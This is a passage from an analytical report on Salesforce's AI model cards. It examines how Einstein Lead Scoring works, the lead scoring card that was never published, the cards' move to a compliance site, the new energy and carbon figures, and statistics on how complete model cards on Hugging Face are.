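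Eighteen of the 20 participants found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Sixteen praised its visual and interactive elements, and 15 praised the chance to add examples. But 16 suggested improvements, five found parts of the interface confusing, and four felt overloaded with information. In the earlier interviews, one expert was concerned that letting readers run their own tests makes a card more subjective and weakens the standard format.

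These results are good evidence about what people find confusing, but weaker evidence that interactivity reduces the confusion. The prototype also changed the wording and layout, and participants preferred it "with or without interactivity". Everyone in the second group saw the standard card first, then watched the researchers demonstrate their own design, which may have encouraged favorable answers. The interviews recorded opinions and did not measure whether anyone made a better decision about a model.

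The researchers also list 11 of the 20 "non-experts" as advanced or expert in machine learning or data science, including a machine learning developer. A marketer deciding whether to trust Engagement Frequency would probably have more trouble with a standard card than they did.

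## The lead scoring card, the compliance site and the energy figures, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Salesforce listed a card for Einstein Lead Scoring among those "currently in development". The feature ranks a company's leads so that its sales staff know whom to call first. Readers have to piece together how it works from setup guides, training lessons and consultants' articles.

### How Einstein Lead Scoring works

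The model learns from a Salesforce customer's past leads. When sales staff decide that a lead is a real prospect, they "convert" it in the software into an account and a contact. The customer chooses whether conversion alone counts as success or whether staff must also have opened an opportunity. Einstein looks for characteristics that converted leads share, then scores each new lead from 1 to 99. Salesforce defines the score as how well a lead fits the customer's conversion patterns, so a score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of converting.

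By default the model considers every field in the lead record except encrypted ones, including fields the customer has added. It also considers the sales activity that staff record, according to *How Salesforce Einstein Lead Scoring Works* (2020), an article by the consultancy CRM Science. Customers can remove fields, and Salesforce's guide suggests removing one that records why a lead failed to convert, which staff would fill in only afterwards. TransmogrifAI was supposed to catch the same problem with the "Closed Deal Amount" field, so Salesforce apparently doesn't rely on the software alone to catch it.

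A company still needs the original minimum of 1,000 leads and 120 conversions to get its own model, now within 200 days. Otherwise it gets the global model. A company can also divide its leads into as many as 35 segments, such as domestic and foreign, and Einstein builds a separate model for each. But each segment has to meet the minimum on its own, and the global model is available only to companies that score all their leads together. A company with too few foreign leads therefore can't get a separate model for them, and its domestic leads will dominate the shared one.

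Salesforce's guide does not name the algorithms. *How Einstein Lead Scoring Works on Your Prospect Datanaiv*, an article by Tectonic, another consultancy, lists logistic regression, random forests and naive Bayes as the candidates. Logistic regression gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.

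Naive Bayes is the easiest to work through by hand. Suppose a company had 1,000 leads and converted 120 of them, and referrals made up half of the converted leads but a fifth of the other 880. That makes 60 converted referrals and 176 unconverted ones, so a new referral has a 60 in 236 chance of converting, or about 25%, compared with 12% for leads in general. The algorithm makes a similar adjustment for each further characteristic. It is called "naive" because it treats the characteristics as unrelated, even when they are related, as when most referrals come from the same industry.

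Salesforce rebuilds the model about every ten days, as it does for opportunity scoring. CRM Science says Salesforce updates individual scores every few hours, while Tectonic says it does so every hour.

Sales staff see each score with the details that raised or lowered it most. Salesforce's *Target the Best Leads*, a training lesson set at a fictional company, presents this as the reason sales staff can trust the scores. Showing these details partly meets Salesforce's 2020 commitment to explain its predictions, although the explanation goes to the seller rather than the person being scored.

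The lesson also advises staff to sort their leads by score and start at the top, which makes the scores hard to check. Suppose 100 leads get high scores and 100 get low ones, but every lead has a 10% chance of converting if someone calls and no chance otherwise. If staff call everyone in the first group and only 20 people in the second, they will convert about 10 and 2. Einstein's dashboard, which reports conversion rates by score, would show 10% for the high scores and 2% for the low ones, though the scores were worthless. The next version of the model would learn from those results. A company could avoid this by having staff call a few leads at random.

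Old habits can enter the model in the same way. In the lesson, some experienced staff favor urban leads before the company adopts Einstein. Their past conversions would partly reflect whom they chose to call, but the lesson says Einstein will find "the true patterns" in those conversions.

Salesforce has disclosed one specific precaution against bias. According to another of its lessons, *Recognize Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, lead and opportunity scoring do not use names as factors, because a first name can be a proxy for gender, race or country of origin. This is better than the Engagement Frequency card's general assurance about demographic data because it identifies a proxy and explains the problem, but it covers only that proxy. The setup guide doesn't exclude postcodes, and the lesson doesn't address email addresses, many of which contain a name.

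### What happened to the card

In May 2023, Salesforce listed three model cards as in development, for lead scoring, a marketing feature listed as "ECI Email and Mobile" and the Einstein Platform's sentiment analysis, and promised "many others". By August 2024, it had removed the list of forthcoming cards. It had published none of the three under those names, and the only new entry among the published cards was a second one for the Subject Line Tester. On 28 May 2026, the published list had the same 22 cards as in August 2024.

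Web searches turn up no published model card for lead scoring, although the feature still appears in Salesforce's 2026 legal documentation. Its use of per-customer models does not rule out a card, since Opportunity Scoring works in much the same way and has one. Lead scoring also has a global model, and Salesforce began publishing cards for global models in 2020.

The guides and lessons cover much of what a model card would, including the model's purpose, inputs, minimum data and refresh schedule, but they contain no test results, either overall or for separate groups. Salesforce advises customers not to judge the model in a sandbox, a test copy of their system, because a sandbox holds too little data. A company would therefore normally learn how well lead scoring works for its business only after turning it on for real leads.

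### The move to the compliance site

By spring 2026 Salesforce had put model cards on its compliance site, alongside its certificates and audit documents. The site listed 16 cards that spring and 21 by November. The five additions were:

- Account Match v1, First Name Match v1 and Text Eval, all dated 2 June
- HyperClassifier and Moirai, both dated 1 September

Judging by their names, the first two determine whether two records refer to the same company or person. Moirai forecasts time series, such as monthly sales.

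Each archived copy of the table shows only ten rows, and together the copies list 15 of the 21 cards. The ten identified cards from the spring are all for marketing features, including Engagement Frequency and Send Time Optimization. All ten are dated 18 February 2026, which looks more like the date of a bulk upload than of ten separate revisions. The date is therefore weak evidence that Salesforce rechecked the cards' descriptions of the models.

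One of the other six cards could be for lead scoring. The table lists cards from newest to oldest, and alphabetically within each date, so an "Einstein Lead Scoring Model" dated 18 February would appear just before the card for Messaging Insights, but none does. If the site has a lead scoring card, it must have an earlier date or a different name.

According to its introduction, the site includes "all published model cards" for the AI models that Salesforce built. But in May 2026 it had 16 entries, while the company's blog listed 22 cards. Ten of the 22 match the identified marketing cards on the site. That leaves six entries for the other twelve, which include CTRL, the optical character recognition model and Opportunity Scoring, so at least six of them had no entry of their own. Salesforce doesn't explain the difference, and its blog still directs readers to the compliance site for the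 latest versions.

The entries contain little information. Salesforce's *Model Card* entry for HyperClassifier, for example, has a one-sentence description, a list of related services and a link to the card itself. In that sentence, the company describes the card as covering the model's tasks and the products that use it, but doesn't mention performance.

The move also changed the cards' formal status. In an April 2026 guide to its AI resources, Salesforce (2026) classed them as "Documentation" under its main services agreement, along with its certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It put its ethics reports and blog posts under "Informational Resources". Software suppliers commonly promise that a product will work as its documentation describes, so a customer might have a stronger complaint if a card was wrong. That would make the cards more reliable, but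 it also gives Salesforce a reason to keep exact performance figures out of them.

The same guide lists the company's benchmark for AI agents in the informational group. The benchmark compares agents and models on accuracy, cost, speed, trust and safety, and sustainability, using real customer-management data and expert judgments. A buyer would hope to find such results on a card. The 2018 format has no heading for safety tests, and a customer using Salesforce's models would have to look for those tests in other documents.

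### Energy and carbon figures

In June 2026 Salesforce added a section on environmental impact to some of its cards, beginning with First Name Match, Account Match and TextEval. Salesforce's *Measuring AI's Environmental Impact* explains that the section estimates energy use and carbon emissions for three phases: pre-training, when a model learns general patterns from a large body of data; post-training, when its developers adapt it to its job; and inference, when the finished model is used.

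Salesforce calculates the figures with AI Energy Score, a method it helped develop. It is an open-source resource from Hugging Face, according to *Salesforce expands disclosures about AI environmental impact*, a report by the sustainable business news site Trellis. The calculation uses the type of hardware, how heavily the model uses the graphics processors (GPUs), how long they run and the region of the data center.

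Hardware, utilisation and running time determine how much electricity is used, and the region determines how much carbon each unit of electricity produces. Eight processors drawing an average of 400 watts each for 100 hours use 320 kilowatt-hours. That produces 128 kilograms of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, but only 16 kilograms on a grid that emits 0.05. It's helpful that Salesforce reports energy as well as carbon, because a carbon figure alone could make an inefficient model look good if it ran on a clean grid.

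Inference is the hardest phase to estimate. Training is a single process on known machines, as Trellis explains, while the impact of inference varies with where the model runs. The total also depends on how much customers use the model. For a model that compares records, a figure per thousand comparisons would therefore be more useful to a customer than a total.

Salesforce illustrates its announcement with the completed section for TextEval, but neither the announcement's text nor Trellis quotes an energy or carbon figure for any model. The company says customers can now choose between models with similar performance and "vastly different carbon footprints". The first three models offer little such choice, because a company that needs to match first names can't use a model that matches accounts. The section covers only models that Salesforce trained itself. Sunya Norman, the company's senior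 vice president of impact, told Trellis that many customers hoped other model providers would follow, and that Salesforce would add more models as measurement became easier.

Salesforce calls itself "one of the first companies" to publish this information on model cards across all three phases, and Trellis calls it "unique" among enterprise software companies. Carbon figures on model cards were not new. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found 639 cards with an environmental section on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Model-building tools had written about 85% of those sections automatically. Salesforce's narrower claim may still be right, since it applies only to cards that cover all three phases. Trellis does not compare Salesforce's cards with other companies' to support the word "unique".

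### What other developers put on their cards

Liang and colleagues examined all 74,970 models then on Hugging Face. Only 32,111, about 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained, and looked separately at the cards of the 100 most downloaded models.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 cards |
|---|---|---|
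| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These figures are four years old, and a keyword search can't show whether a section is accurate. The figures also cover many hobbyists' models, so they are a low standard for a large company. Still, the omissions resemble those on Salesforce's marketing cards. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections that developers had filled in gave results, or about 4% of all cards, and those results tended to be averages over a whole test set instead of separate figures for each group.

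Completion rates were rising for the training and environmental sections and falling for the others. Automation probably explains much of the rise for the environmental section, since many of the entries came from software. Salesforce has likewise built its energy estimates into the process its developers use to evaluate models.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card affects a model's popularity. In November 2022 one of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. To account for changes affecting all models, the team compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately relative to the others. This suggests that cards attract users, but it doesn't show that cards help people choose a more suitable model or use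 it more carefully.

The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. A card for lead scoring would take longer, because Salesforce would have to gather test results and presumably have lawyers review it, but three years is still a long time for a document of that length.
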